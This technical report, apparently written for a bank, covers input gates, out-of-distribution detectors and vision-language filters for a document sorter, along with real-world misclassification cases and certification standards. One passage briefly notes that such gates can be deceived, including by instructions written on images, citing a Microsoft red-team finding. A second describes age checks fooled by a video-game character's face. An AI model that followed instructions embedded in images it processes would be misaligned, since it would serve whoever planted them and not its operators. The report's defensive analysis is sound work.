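Like an autoencoder, a one-class model needs only valid examples for training. A simple version applies the nearest-neighbour score to features from a general-purpose network rather than from the classifier. Its success depends mainly on the features. Cohen and colleagues scored each image by how far its compressed code was from the centre of the codes, but this missed most of the outliers. In the document experiments, by contrast, features from an image network with no document-specific training separated receipts from the known classes almost perfectly.

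A two-class gate also needs negative examples, which largely determine what it can reject. Han and colleagues tested such a gate with software from an Android app at a South Korean hospital. The app assesses pressure ulcers, which are skin injuries caused by prolonged pressure. A detector marks possible ulcers in a photograph, and a classifier then assigns each to one of four stages. The classifier has no option for normal skin, so it assigns a stage to every false detection.

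The team placed the gate between the detector and the classifier. To find useful negative examples, they ran the detector on 1,290 photographs of bare skin and of red or round objects such as tomatoes and lipstick. They trained the gate to reject 2,940 patches that the detector had marked in these photographs, along with 802 random patches. A bank could do the same by collecting the non-documents that its sorter labels most confidently.

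On 1,138 images of normal skin, the system reported an ulcer in 269 (23.6%) without the gate and in 54 (4.7%) with it. The gate kept 106 of the 107 real ulcers that the detector had found, although this figure may overstate the gate's performance because the images of these ulcers had also been used to train the detector. Doubling the detector's confidence threshold was less effective. It left false reports in 141 images, and in a larger set of photographs it reduced the number of ulcers found from 280 to 254 out of 311.

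The classifier's confidence was a poor substitute for the gate. The classifier was more than 90% confident on 44% of the normal skin patches that the detector had marked. Its softmax score separated these patches from real ulcers with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.979 for the gate. With thresholds set to keep 95% of the ulcers, the gate accepted 9% of the skin patches, while scores based on the classifier's confidence accepted between 69% and 73%.

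The gate wrongly accepted 122 of 147 diabetic foot ulcers (83%), and the classifier then gave them pressure ulcer stages. Its negative examples had included skin and household objects but no other types of wound. Three newly trained gates with different designs also accepted between 102 and 133 of the foot ulcers, so changing the network did not solve the problem.

### Vision-language gates

A vision-language model can filter inputs without any training on the bank's files. The less compute-intensive kind scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The document filter in *IRFL* works this way.

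That filter was the last of several. The team had already used text recognition to remove images with more than a few words, which made up 15% of the total. Documents missed by this step made up another 2%. The final filter therefore received documents whose text the software had missed, so its results may not carry over to ordinary passports and invoices.

The calibration sample was also small, with only 260 images in the first search, and the paper does not give the number of documents among them. Even if there were 60 and the filter caught all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 4.9%. The reported error rates also seem to come from the search that chose the threshold, which would bias them downward. In a batch of 1,000 images with 20 documents, a filter that caught every document and wrongly removed 1% of the other images would remove the 20 documents and about 10 other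 images, so roughly two-thirds of its removals would be correct.

*BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* reports a larger test on 1,500 files from an engineering archive. CLIP correctly identified 92.0% of text documents and 94.5% of drawings. A gate that admitted only text documents would therefore reject 8.0% of them and accept 5.5% of drawings. Adding hand-written rules cut false acceptances to 2.3% but raised false rejections to 8.7%. A model that used only text was no better than guessing, because it classified almost every drawing as a document.

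The more compute-intensive kind of vision-language gate answers a question in words. Miah and colleagues tested 14 such models on 19,004 pairs of images and questions from medicine, documents and other fields. The images fell into four equal groups, which were images that matched the question, images from the same field that didn't match, images from a different field, and plain black images.

With an ordinary prompt, the models answered most questions about the wrong images without expressing doubt. The team then asked the models to classify each image as related, unrelated or blank. The table shows the results as false acceptance rates. Newer models have since superseded Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4.

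| Model | Invalid images accepted, ordinary prompt | Invalid images accepted, asked to classify | Accuracy, asked to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 81.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 100% | 12% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 79% | 35.1% |
| Gate based on CLIP | – | 10% | 83.5% |

Asking directly made a large difference for the strongest models but a much smaller one for some weaker models. Phi-3.5-Vision had a low false acceptance rate only because it called nearly every image unrelated. The last row shows a separate gate that compares the question with patches of the image inside CLIP and needs no answer from the larger model.

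SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, detected images from a different field more reliably (AUROC 0.938) than wrong images from the same field (0.790). *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports the same pattern for another gate, with 0.992 for blank images, 0.963 for a different field and 0.818 for the same field. These results are encouraging for detecting a photo of a toy among passport scans. However, both studies measured whether an image fits a particular question, so the bank would have to test separately how well a filter recognises documents. Miah and colleagues also used completely black images as their blanks, which are easier to recognise than a scanned white page with dust and a fold.

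Results were less encouraging in *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on screening medical images. Each task showed four or nine images, and the model had to find one that didn't belong, such as a flipped scan or the wrong body part, or report that all were consistent. The best model averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for a human expert.

Many models found faults in good images. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 74% of tasks with a faulty image but 26% of those without one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 69% and 3%. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the task. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model, scored 86% when asked to state the location of the faulty image and 24% when asked to choose it from a list. Although comparing nine scans is harder than recognising a toy, and the models were small or are now old, the results are a good reason to measure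 false rejections separately and to test the exact prompt that the system will use.

Answering in words also takes longer. In one of Miah and colleagues' configurations, the vision-language model took about 2.7 seconds per input, while the blank check and CLIP-based checks together took 0.17 seconds. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) compared three vision-language models with a specialised image model of fewer than 50 million parameters at identifying private images. The small model was more accurate and about a hundred times faster. A bank could therefore use a large model to label past uploads, have people check a sample of the labels, and train a small two-class gate on the labelled uploads.

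### Choosing between a gate, a detector and a reject class

Gates are better suited to catching accidents than to stopping fraud. A gate is itself a classifier, so it makes mistakes and people can deceive it. Bouman and Heskes warn that attackers could exploit foreign inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs well. A vision-language gate may also respond to writing in the picture, as Microsoft's red team found with instructions placed on images. Even a perfect type check will admit the fake identity card with a monkey's face.

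Han and colleagues also tried the main alternative to a separate gate, retraining the existing model with negative examples. Adding 533 pictures without ulcers to the detector's training data reduced the number of normal skin images with false reports from 268 to 62, close to the 54 left by the gate. The retrained detector found 106 of 110 ulcers, one fewer than before and the same number as with the gate. Han and colleagues conclude that neither method has proved superior.

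The gate can only remove outputs, and the classifier treats every input that passes exactly as before. After retraining, however, the detector missed three ulcers that it had previously found and found two that it had previously missed. A developer who adds a gate therefore has less to retest than one who retrains the detector.

A gate's independence from the classifier depends on its design. Bui and colleagues describe a version in which one network both rebuilds the image and classifies it. Sharing a network can save computation, but a fault in the shared features can affect both the gate and the classifier. Even separate models can fail on the same inputs if they learn from the same documents. The table compares a separate gate with the two methods built into the classifier. The knee X-ray study included both built-in methods, and its results for the reject class depended heavily on the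 choice of unwanted images.

| | Input gate | OOD detector | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Valid inputs; a two-class gate also needs varied non-documents, while a vision-language gate may need only enough labelled examples to set and test a threshold | Usually the classifier's own training data, plus valid inputs to set a threshold | Varied unwanted inputs, added to the classifier's training data |
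| What it tends to miss | Unlisted document types, objects that resemble documents and, with autoencoders, very plain images | Inputs whose features overlap with those of a known class | Kinds of unwanted input that were missing from training |
| Independence from the classifier | High if it is a separate model with its own training data | Low, because it relies on the classifier's outputs or features | None, because it is part of the classifier |
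| Cost | An extra model to run, from a fraction of a second to several seconds per upload | Little for scores based on outputs, more for nearest-neighbour searches | Almost nothing extra in use, but the developer must retrain the classifier |
| Upkeep | Retest when the sources of valid documents or the kinds of unwanted upload change | Recalibrate and retest whenever the classifier changes | Retrain and retest the whole classifier to add new kinds of unwanted input |

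## Observations of systems in use

Systems in daily use receive whatever the public gives them, including foreign inputs that researchers did not think to collect for experiments. News outlets occasionally report one of their mistakes.

### A T-shirt in a bus lane

In 2021, David and Paula Knight of Surrey received a fine for driving in a bus lane in Bath, although they had not been there. The council's photograph showed a pedestrian in a top with the word "knitter" on it, and no car. The camera had read the word as the couple's number plate, KN19 TER, according to the BBC's *Bus lane camera mistakes woman's sweater for number plate*.

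Most modern British plates have two letters, two digits and three more letters. Five of the seven letters in "knitter" already match the Knights' plate. The I looks like a 1, and Mr Knight said that the pedestrian's handbag covered one letter. A plate reader designed to find digits in the middle may have supplied them. If this guess about the software is right, the plate reader is similar to the document sorter, because it can only return number plates and so turns a word into one. Either nothing checked that the picture contained a vehicle, or the check failed.

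A person could still have caught the mistake. Middlesbrough Council, which also uses a bus lane camera, has enforcement staff check the recordings. In the Bath case, Shah (2021) reports in *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top* that Mrs Knight concluded nobody had looked at the picture before the fine went out. The fine rose from £60 to £90 because the couple hadn't paid within 30 days. When she contacted the council, a member of staff first told her she had to pay, then looked at the photograph and burst out laughing.

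The council cancelled the fine. Its cabinet member for transport said this "doesn't happen often". Neither the BBC nor Shah reports any change to the camera or to how staff check its results.

### Age checks and a video-game character

In July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act began requiring age checks on sites that show pornography and on some that carry other content harmful to children. Many sites use software that estimates a person's age from a picture of their face. Cuthbertson's *Age verification checks for porn sites aren't working* reports that on the first morning, people discovered that an image of a photo-realistic video-game character could get past two of these systems, Persona at Reddit and k-ID at Discord. heise online's *Opposition to the Online Safety Act in the UK is growing* attributes the demonstration to a software developer, citing the technology site The Verge.

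The character looks like an adult, so the age estimate itself may have been reasonable. The systems failed to establish that a living person was in front of the camera. The industry calls this step liveness detection, and it acts as an input filter by determining whether the age estimator should process the picture.

Many services set a "challenge age", most often 21, and ask anyone who looks younger for a second kind of proof. This helps when the software takes a 17-year-old for 19, but it doesn't stop someone from using a picture of a 40-year-old who doesn't exist, so a stricter age limit can't replace an input filter.

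Other reported failures have different causes. In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from major social media platforms. A mother there said a face check had confirmed her 14-year-old son's age as 23, according to NDTV's *Dog Photos, VPNs, Fake IDs*. An input gate would not have helped, because a boy's face is the kind of input the software is built for. A 13-year-old said she had passed another check with a photo of her mother. Liveness detection should stop that, but a gate that checks only for a human face would accept the photo.

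Cuthbertson reports no response from Persona or k-ID. Discord now asks users to record a short video of themselves or upload an identity document with a selfie, though this doesn't prove that the company changed anything because of the game character.

More is known about the industry as a whole. For its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, obtained answers from 32 services, which together completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. Of the 29 services that estimated age from faces, 25 mentioned liveness detection, two used video selfies, which Ofcom counts as a form of liveness detection, and two were exploring it. The sample isn't representative, and the answers date from several months after the game character got through, so they don't show what was in place at the time.

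Ofcom distinguishes technical accuracy, which is how well a method works under laboratory conditions, from robustness, which is how well it works in actual use. The services provided more evidence of technical accuracy than of robustness. Most had dealt with some obvious ways of cheating, but fewer could show that they had systematically tested their systems under real conditions. Some cited independent certificates or their suppliers' tests instead.

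Ofcom reports that about 10% of internet users aged 15 to 17 still used dating apps in December 2025, despite the apps' age checks. After Ofcom raised problems with the operators, they began to introduce liveness detection and challenge ages.

Operators also have to allow for repeated attempts. Eleven of the 32 services withdraw a method after repeated failures, and a few limit retries or impose a waiting period. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 5% of invalid pictures, and each new picture has an independent chance of getting through. Someone who sends ten different pictures then has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A limit of three attempts cuts this to 14%. Sending the same picture again may not help. Four services with their own face-estimation software told Ofcom that the same input always produces the same output.

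The bank should count failures per customer as well as per upload, because a customer who doesn't understand why the gate rejected one picture may keep sending others until one is accepted.

A single wrong acceptance can also give a child access for years. Most of the services don't routinely repeat the check for active users, often because they store the yes-or-no result with the account.

### One user's document sorter

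In *Document Classifier failing to classify unstructured docs* (2025), a post on the community forum of the business software company Appian, a user describes training Appian's document classifier on 21 medical certificates and 12 statutory documents. About 80% of the incoming files were medical certificates, and the user wanted the system to extract data only from those. But the classifier also labelled unrelated files as medical certificates with high confidence, including a blood report and a training exercise about Appian's software.

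This is one user's account. It gives no scores and no count of the unrelated files, and nobody on the forum reports reproducing the problem.

The account fits the theory. The user mentions only two classes, so a softmax classifier's top answer would always score at least 50%. Medical certificates made up 21 of the 33 training documents, or 64%. Kang and colleagues found that networks' predictions drift towards the training proportions on unfamiliar inputs, which would make "medical certificate" the default answer, with about 64% confidence. If "high confidence" meant well above 64%, something else contributed, perhaps features that the unrelated files shared with the certificates. The blood report is also a near-OOD input, because it is a medical document of a type the classifier had never learned.

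Another forum member suggested training on equal numbers of each type, with about 50 statutory documents. That could remove the bias towards medical certificates, but the classifier would still give every file one of two labels. The second suggestion was to create a "Random/Invalid" type, trained on as broad a set of documents as possible. The success of this reject class would depend on how well its training examples covered later files.

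Four days after this reply, the user had started making the changes and saw the metrics change. That is some sign of an effect, but the user didn't report whether the classifier still labelled the blood report as a medical certificate. The other member had copied the advice from "a similar thread", so someone else may have had the same problem, or the same user may have asked twice.

### Which mistakes become public

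Whether a mistake becomes known depends largely on who bears the consequences. The Knights stood to lose £90, and they had a photograph that proved their case and a story people found funny. A teenager who gets past an age check has good reason to keep quiet. A business that files a blood report as a medical certificate finds out only if someone checks the results.

The T-shirt error became a story only because the camera's reading happened to match a registered plate. Otherwise, the council would have had nobody to fine. If, for example, one in 50 misread pieces of clothing matched a registered plate, then for every wrongly fined driver there would be 49 misreadings that no member of the public could complain about.

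One public report is therefore compatible with very different error rates. The table compares two invented gates.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-type inputs received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly accepted | 20 | 500 |
| Chance that an acceptance becomes public | 1 in 20 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected public reports | 1 | 1 |

Gate B is 25 times worse, but a newspaper reader would see no difference. A lack of reports about a system is even weaker evidence, because the system may work, few people may use it, or nobody may be checking.

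Several news stories can also rest on a single claim. NDTV mentions in one line that an Australian user "reportedly" got past an age check with a photo of a golden retriever. Techdirt's opinion piece *Australia's Social Media Ban Goes Into Effect* concludes that a dog can pass age verification, but the news passage it quotes relies on a teenager's word and doesn't identify the app. Without a test or a response from the operator, the incident doesn't count as a confirmed failure of the age check.

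Collections of incidents inherit these problems and can add new mistakes. According to the AI Incident Database's description of *Incident 171*, a Bath resident was fined because of text on her own shirt. According to the BBC, the fine went to a couple in Surrey, and the shirt belonged to a stranger. A researcher who relied on the database's description would miss that the system had penalised people who were nowhere near the camera.

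Ofcom faced the same difficulty with age checks. It concluded that circumvention "appears low" but warned that reporting bias may hide some of it. Children may not admit to getting around a check, even in a survey. The figure for teenagers on dating services is more informative because a research company directly measures which apps its panel members use. That figure still isn't the false acceptance rate of a face check, since some of those teenagers may have used an adult's identity document or asked an older relative to help.

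The services' own figures don't show how often face estimation was wrong. Of the people who completed it, 58% were classified as adults. The other 42% may include children it correctly stopped, adults who looked younger than the challenge age, and adults whose pictures it misjudged for other reasons. The number of successful appeals would give some idea of how many adults it wrongly turned away, but only six of the 32 services supplied that figure. Appeals don't reveal children who were wrongly accepted, because people don't appeal when they are let in. Ten services let users report accounts that seem to belong to children, which can reveal some of these cases.

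### Eye screening in Thailand

Researchers can learn much more about an input filter's refusals by watching it in use. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses there photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for damage that can lead to blindness. They had been sending the photographs to specialists elsewhere, and the results could take weeks. Google's system could give a result during the visit, but only if it accepted the photograph.

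The system refused photographs with blur or dark areas, even when its disease model could have made a strong prediction from them. During the first six months, it refused 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. All the images submitted were supposed to be photographs of eyes, so the system was checking quality, corresponding to the third stage of the bank's layered gate. The refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would recognise the wrong type of input.

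Lighting was a major reason for the refusals. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes it easier to photograph the retina, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses also had to work quickly because many patients were waiting. The photographs they normally took had been good enough for a specialist to read, and some nurses were frustrated when the system refused images they could interpret themselves. They spent extra time retaking the pictures.

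Under the original study rules, a patient whose photograph the system rejected had to see an eye specialist, often at a distant hospital. Someone with healthy eyes could lose a day's pay making the trip. Some nurses feared causing this hardship, so they discouraged patients from joining the study.

The share of patients who have a photograph refused can be higher than the share of photographs refused. Suppose each patient needs one usable photograph of each eye. If the system refused each photograph independently 21% of the time, 1 − 0.79², or 38%, of patients would have at least one refusal. If every affected patient had both photographs refused, the figure would be 21%. The actual figure would probably be between the two, because a bright room or small pupils can spoil both photographs. The same calculation applies to a bank that asks for photographs of the front and back of a document.

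The team later changed the fallback so that a refused photograph no longer led automatically to a referral. An eye specialist would first review it with the patient's medical record. This reduced unnecessary travel without loosening the quality check. A document sorter could similarly send a slightly blurred image of a passport to staff before asking the customer for another.

The system refused 393 of 1,838 images (21%), and some of those refusals were surely right. Specialists would have to decide which of the refused images were usable to calculate a false rejection rate, and look for unusable images among the 1,445 accepted ones to calculate a false acceptance rate. The nurses' complaints couldn't reveal wrongly accepted images, because the nurses had no reason to complain when the system accepted an image.

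### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists use a check that is closer to the bank's type gate. Camera traps take pictures when something moves in front of them, and moving grass can trigger them, so surveys often produce many pictures with no animal. A species classifier without a way to reject these pictures would have to assign a species to each one.

SpeciesNet, which Google released as open-source software in March 2025, combines two models. A detector called MegaDetector locates animals, people and vehicles. A classifier trained on more than 65 million images then assigns each detected animal one of over 2,000 labels. These include broader groups as well as species, so the system can return "deer family" when its confidence in any one species of deer is low. The bank's equivalent would be "identity document, type unknown", which would be much more useful to staff than a wrong guess of "passport".

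*To Crop or Not to Crop* (Gadot, Istrate and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detecting the animal first helps to identify it. On a large collection with many rare species, adding the detector improved the F1 score, averaged with equal weight for each species, by around 25%. For each species, F1 combines the share of pictures labelled as that species that do show it with the share of pictures showing it that are labelled correctly. Much of the benefit may come from cropping, which gives the classifier a close-up of the animal with less background, so the 25% doesn't measure how well the detector filters inputs.

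In a wildlife survey, wrongly rejected pictures go unnoticed because the animals can't object, as a bank customer whose passport is rejected probably would. Suppose a forest camera takes 1,000 pictures of deer and 1,000 of mice, and the detector finds 99% of the deer and 80% of the mice. The ecologist receives 990 pictures of deer and 800 of mice, and may conclude that mice visit the spot about a fifth less often than deer. To discover the error, someone has to check a sample of the pictures marked as empty.

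### Finding what got through

The bank has to sample from accepted uploads, and a random sample may contain few wrong-type inputs or none. In the earlier example with 100,000 uploads, the looser threshold let through 20 of the 100 wrong-type inputs, along with about 97,900 valid documents. If staff checked 1,000 accepted uploads at random, there would be an 81% chance of finding none of the 20. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 13,600.

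They can do better by starting with the uploads that the detector nearly refused. In that example, 15 of the 20 wrong-type inputs had middle foreignness scores, as did about 8,000 valid documents. A random sample of 1,000 uploads from this group would have an 86% chance of including at least one wrong-type input. The other five had low scores, so the bank should also keep checking some low-scoring uploads.

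Later steps in the process can also help staff find such errors. The program that extracts passport numbers will probably find none on the toy, and staff could review every supposed passport without a detected number. Some will be genuine passports with unreadable numbers, which the bank would want to know about anyway.

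## Standards and rules: how an operating envelope is written down

The bank has so far defined its envelope in one line, as scanned or photographed single pages of passports, invoices and bank statements. A tester could not work from this because it doesn't specify how blurred a passport may be, whether a stained invoice counts, or what the system should do with a toy. Published guidance can help the bank fill these gaps, and certification schemes show which parts of an envelope external laboratories test. A written requirement shows only what its writers ask for, so testing is needed to find out whether a product meets it and whether meeting it prevents errors.

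### The application boundary

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for writing an envelope. The guideline, also called the AI Assessment Catalog, comes mainly from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and first appeared in German in 2021. It is meant to turn abstract demands, such as those in the European Commission's draft AI regulation of the time, into points that a developer can document and an auditor can check.

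The developer first describes the application domain, the set of inputs that the system is meant to receive in operation and process correctly. The description should include examples and distinguish the domain from similar ones for which nobody has assessed the system. The bank would write "passports, but not residence permits or driving licences".

Next, the developer lists the disturbances that could affect these inputs, such as sensor noise, distortion, a badly placed object or a change in the weather. For each one, the developer estimates how often it will occur, how strong it will be and how much damage a wrong answer could do. The application boundary is the highest level of disturbance at which the system should still work. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest expressing it as a number where possible, such as the share of a pedestrian hidden from the camera.

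Suppose the bank sets its boundary for tilt at 30 degrees, perhaps after looking for the angle at which errors rise, as Advai does. If the sorter misreads a passport tilted by 25 degrees, the sorter has failed, but if it misreads one tilted by 50 degrees, the failure is in whatever should have stopped the picture from reaching the sorter.

| Input | Bank's example | Developer's task |
|---|---|---|
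| Ordinary, inside the domain | A clean passport scan | Show that training and test data cover such inputs, and meet a stated accuracy |
| Disturbed, inside the boundary | A passport tilted by 25 degrees | Set a target for each kind of disturbance and test it separately |
| Outside the boundary | A passport tilted by 50 degrees, or a toy | Decide whether to intercept it, and plan what happens next |

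The test data for disturbances must vary more than the training data. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that an image classifier trained only on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may learn to handle that angle and still fail at 45 degrees.

The developer first works out what would happen if the system processed inputs from outside the boundary unchecked, assuming both the worst possible output and a random one. If the system labelled a toy as a passport, a false number might end up in a customer's record, whereas labelling it as an invoice might only waste a clerk's time. The developer must also consider inputs far beyond the boundary that could still turn up, and justify in writing any decision not to detect them. Even a fixed machine beside a conveyor belt could receive such an input if a person ended up on the belt.

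The guideline has no "low" category for reliability needs, so developers can't avoid this work by declaring their system harmless. The rationale is that if wrong answers did no damage, a program that gave random answers would be just as useful.

Each kind of input that the system should intercept needs a planned response, such as handing control to the user, and the developer records both in a table. The detection method needs its own targets for reliability and response time. If several safeguards complement one another, the developer must also show that the risk of them failing together is manageable. For example, the two layers of the "watchdog" for handwritten digits sometimes failed on the same picture.

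Poretschkin and colleagues describe an extrapolation test to prepare for foreign inputs of kinds that nobody foresaw. The developer splits the data into structurally different parts, treats one part as foreign, retrains the system on the rest and checks whether the detector catches the part left out. The bank could leave out bank statements and retrain on passports and invoices. Because bank statements are documents, this would be a fair test for unlisted documents but a weak one for toys.

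The guideline also comes close to requiring an input gate. Where possible, developers must check during live operation that inputs have the right format, are of adequate technical quality and are admissible. Depending on how complex the data are, they must also check "the semantic proximity to the use case". For pictures sent in by the public, that seems to require some check of what the picture shows. But developers can choose the method, and could use an OOD detector instead of a separate gate.

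Poretschkin and colleagues do not set error rates. Developers choose and justify their own targets, and if a system misses one, they document the shortfall and assess the remaining risk. Two banks could therefore both follow the guideline and accept very different proportions of toys.

### The operational design domain

Developers of autonomous vehicles call a vehicle's operating envelope its operational design domain, or ODD. According to Hodge and colleagues, it describes both the system and its environment, including limits such as the heaviest rain or strongest wind in which the vehicle should operate. Outside these limits, the safety guarantees may not hold.

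An ODD mainly limits the surroundings a system operates in, while the application boundary limits its inputs. For a car, the two overlap, since heavy rain both changes the road conditions and disturbs the camera image. A document sorter's surroundings include little that matters beyond the customer's camera and lighting, so its operating envelope is mostly a description of its inputs.

People can also take a system outside its ODD on purpose. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. A bank would do much the same if it gave its sorter to a branch in another country without testing it on that country's invoices.

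The review distinguishes the ODD from the part of it that the model has learned. The traffic-sign cases below come from the review, and the document cases are the bank's equivalents.

| Position | Traffic signs, for a car built for Europe | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese sign | A toy |
| Inside the ODD, but too rare in the training data | A sign that appears in only a few training images | A passport in a new layout |
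| Inside the ODD and the data, but badly learned | A sign the model missed because of its training settings | An invoice format the sorter keeps misreading |

An OOD detector compares inputs with the training data, not with the written envelope, so it may well flag the new passport, which the envelope covers, and accept the toy, which the envelope excludes. Developers can make a two-class gate match the envelope more closely by choosing training examples from both sides of the written boundary.

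The highest level of driving automation has no limits on where the vehicle operates, so its ODD covers the whole real world. The bank has an easier task because it can refuse an upload and ask for another.

### What a detector adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Someone must approve it before the system goes into service, and the developers must keep it up to date afterwards. Hodge and colleagues identify tasks for an OOD detector at several stages.

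Before training, a detector can help developers argue that their data are good enough. It may reveal gaps in the data or find images that don't belong, such as a pet among the bank's passport scans. Before release, it can help identify regions of the ODD where the model falls below a safety threshold. Developers can also include the frequency and accuracy of detection in the release criteria.

In operation, the detector's logs provide evidence of whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If the system keeps receiving inputs from outside its ODD, the case may no longer be valid. The developers might then retrain the model and the detector, redraw the ODD and revise the argument.

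Before the detector can support any of this, its developers need evidence that it works. They should set a measurable target and have independent testers check the finished model on data that was not available during training. They also need to show that the rest of the system acts on the detector's output. The detector makes nothing safer if it scores the toy as foreign but the next program still looks for a passport number.

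Scoring each input separately is also not enough. Hodge and colleagues want monitoring to catch both abrupt changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, and gradual ones, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot. For the bank, an abrupt change might be a broken scanner, and a gradual one might be customers moving from scans to phone photographs. If no single upload were strange enough to reject, the bank would notice the shift only by tracking average scores over weeks or months.

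Two cautions in the review apply directly to document sorters. First, in a comparison of 20 detection algorithms, detection became clearly worse when the training labels contained errors. This is a concern for any detector built on RVL-CDIP, where about a tenth of the labels are wrong. Second, although ensembles did well in the calibration experiments, Hodge and colleagues consider them adequate only for checking a model before release and for less critical systems, not for most safety-critical systems during operation.

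The review sorts methods by the argument they might support. A method's category is not evidence that it works on a particular system, so the bank would still have to test its detector on its own uploads.

### What identity-document schemes test

Banks often buy document checks instead of building them, and a buyer may look for a certificate. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes alternatives to passwords, runs a certification programme for software that decides whether an identity document is authentic. The 2022 version of FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* asks each vendor to write a description of its product covering at least:

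- the system and its boundaries;
- the documents it supports;
- the images it needs, for instance their minimum resolution;
- the number of attempts a user gets;
- any adjustable settings and their chosen values; and
- the phones, tablets and computers it supports.

This list amounts to a short operating envelope, but it doesn't cover what the product does with any other input. The laboratory tests the product with images that meet the description, so the digital test includes nothing outside the envelope. The images must have a resolution of at least 300 dots per inch and normally be free of glare, blur and damage. In a separate test, volunteers present their own identity documents under ordinary office or home lighting.

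The digital test uses at least 300 genuine and 300 fraudulent images. To pass, a product must keep the upper end of the 95% confidence interval below 10% for both false rejections and false acceptances. A product could reject 21 of 300 genuine documents (7%) and still meet that limit, using the usual normal approximation. The FIDO Alliance describes the limits as examples that need further discussion, but makes them mandatory for certification in the same chapter.

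A toy belongs in neither set of images. The requirements also exclude detection of "misuse", which they define as simple misuse of the system that is "not necessarily malicious or intentional". Uploading the wrong picture by mistake fits that definition well. But the Philippine card with a monkey's face would probably count as a fraudulent document of the simplest grade, which includes fabricated cards without security features and genuine cards with another photo glued on.

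Misuse remains out of scope in the FIDO Alliance's 2025 requirements, which add documents with electronic chips, and in its 2026 draft of version 2.0. Its *DocAuth Resource Documentation* lists version 1.2 as active and gives 26 February 2026 as the end date for version 1.1.

The draft does at least define the result a toy should produce, a "failure to acquire", in which the system never captures or detects a document. It separates this from a "failure to extract", in which the system captures a document but can't get the data it needs. But the laboratory measures these failures to find out how often products reject genuine documents, and nobody tests whether a product correctly fails to find a document when shown a toy.

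The US Department of Homeland Security takes a similar approach in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports on seven anonymous systems in the 2025 round. The testers used Maryland and California identity documents and fraudulent ones supplied through a government laboratory. They measured false acceptances, false rejections and system errors, and set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each.

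Only one of the seven systems met the minimum on all three measures. Five accepted too many fraudulent documents, and four rejected too many genuine ones. One system rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Strictness alone evidently doesn't keep bad inputs out, since another system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones. That system was more likely to accept a fake licence than a real one.

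Biometric Update and Singal both describe the RIVR tests, and neither mentions any images other than genuine and fraudulent identity documents. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department was adding AI-generated documents and deepfakes in September 2026. These additions address a serious threat by covering better forgeries, but they don't cover accidental uploads.

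Software that checks for a hologram or a machine-readable strip will probably reject most toys because they have neither, but this is a guess that a good result in either scheme would not confirm. A bank that buys such software should ask the vendor for a false acceptance rate on pictures that show no document, or measure one itself. Of the texts in this section, only the Fraunhofer guideline calls for developers to provide anything like a check of input type.

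### A sample envelope for the document sorter

The bank can combine the vendor's description in the FIDO scheme with the planned responses in the Fraunhofer guideline. The limits below are examples, which the bank would replace with figures from its own tests.

| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Accepted types | One page of a passport, invoice or bank statement, scanned or photographed |
| File limits | PDF, JPEG or PNG; one page; no more than 10 MB |
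| Quality limits | Shorter side at least 1,000 pixels; tilt up to 30 degrees; all four corners visible; main text legible |
| Excluded: no document | Blank pages and pictures of objects, people, animals or scenes, including an object lying on a sheet of paper |
| Excluded: other documents | Residence permits, driving licences, menus and every other type not listed above |
| Fallback: no document | Ask for a new upload and show an example; after three refusals, pass the case to a member of staff |
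| Fallback: other documents | Send to a member of staff |
| Fallback: poor quality | Ask once for a better picture, then send to a member of staff |
| Target for valid documents | The type gate rejects fewer than 0.5% |
| Targets for excluded inputs | The gate accepts fewer than 1% of blank pages and fewer than 5% of pictures of objects |
| Target for the classifier | At least 98% of accepted documents of listed types get the right label |
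| Retest triggers | A new classifier, gate or threshold; a new document type or layout; a new upload app or common phone model; an error rate above target in the monthly sample |

The entry for menus settles a case that testers would otherwise argue about. The gate should let a menu through because it is a document, and a later check should send it to staff. If the gate stops the menu instead, the tester records a mismatch with the envelope, even though the bank has no use for the menu.

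The bank should be able to justify the target rates, as Poretschkin and colleagues ask. At the costs used earlier, a gate that caught every invalid upload would break even at a false rejection rate of about 0.9%, so a target of 0.5% leaves room for the gate to miss some invalid uploads.

The targets also determine the size of the tests. To show with 95% confidence that the gate rejects fewer than 0.5% of valid documents, the bank could test 3,000 of them and allow at most 8 rejections. For pictures of objects, it could test 300 and allow at most 8 acceptances. Each picture should show a different object. For blank pages, 300 tests would be just enough if the gate accepted none.

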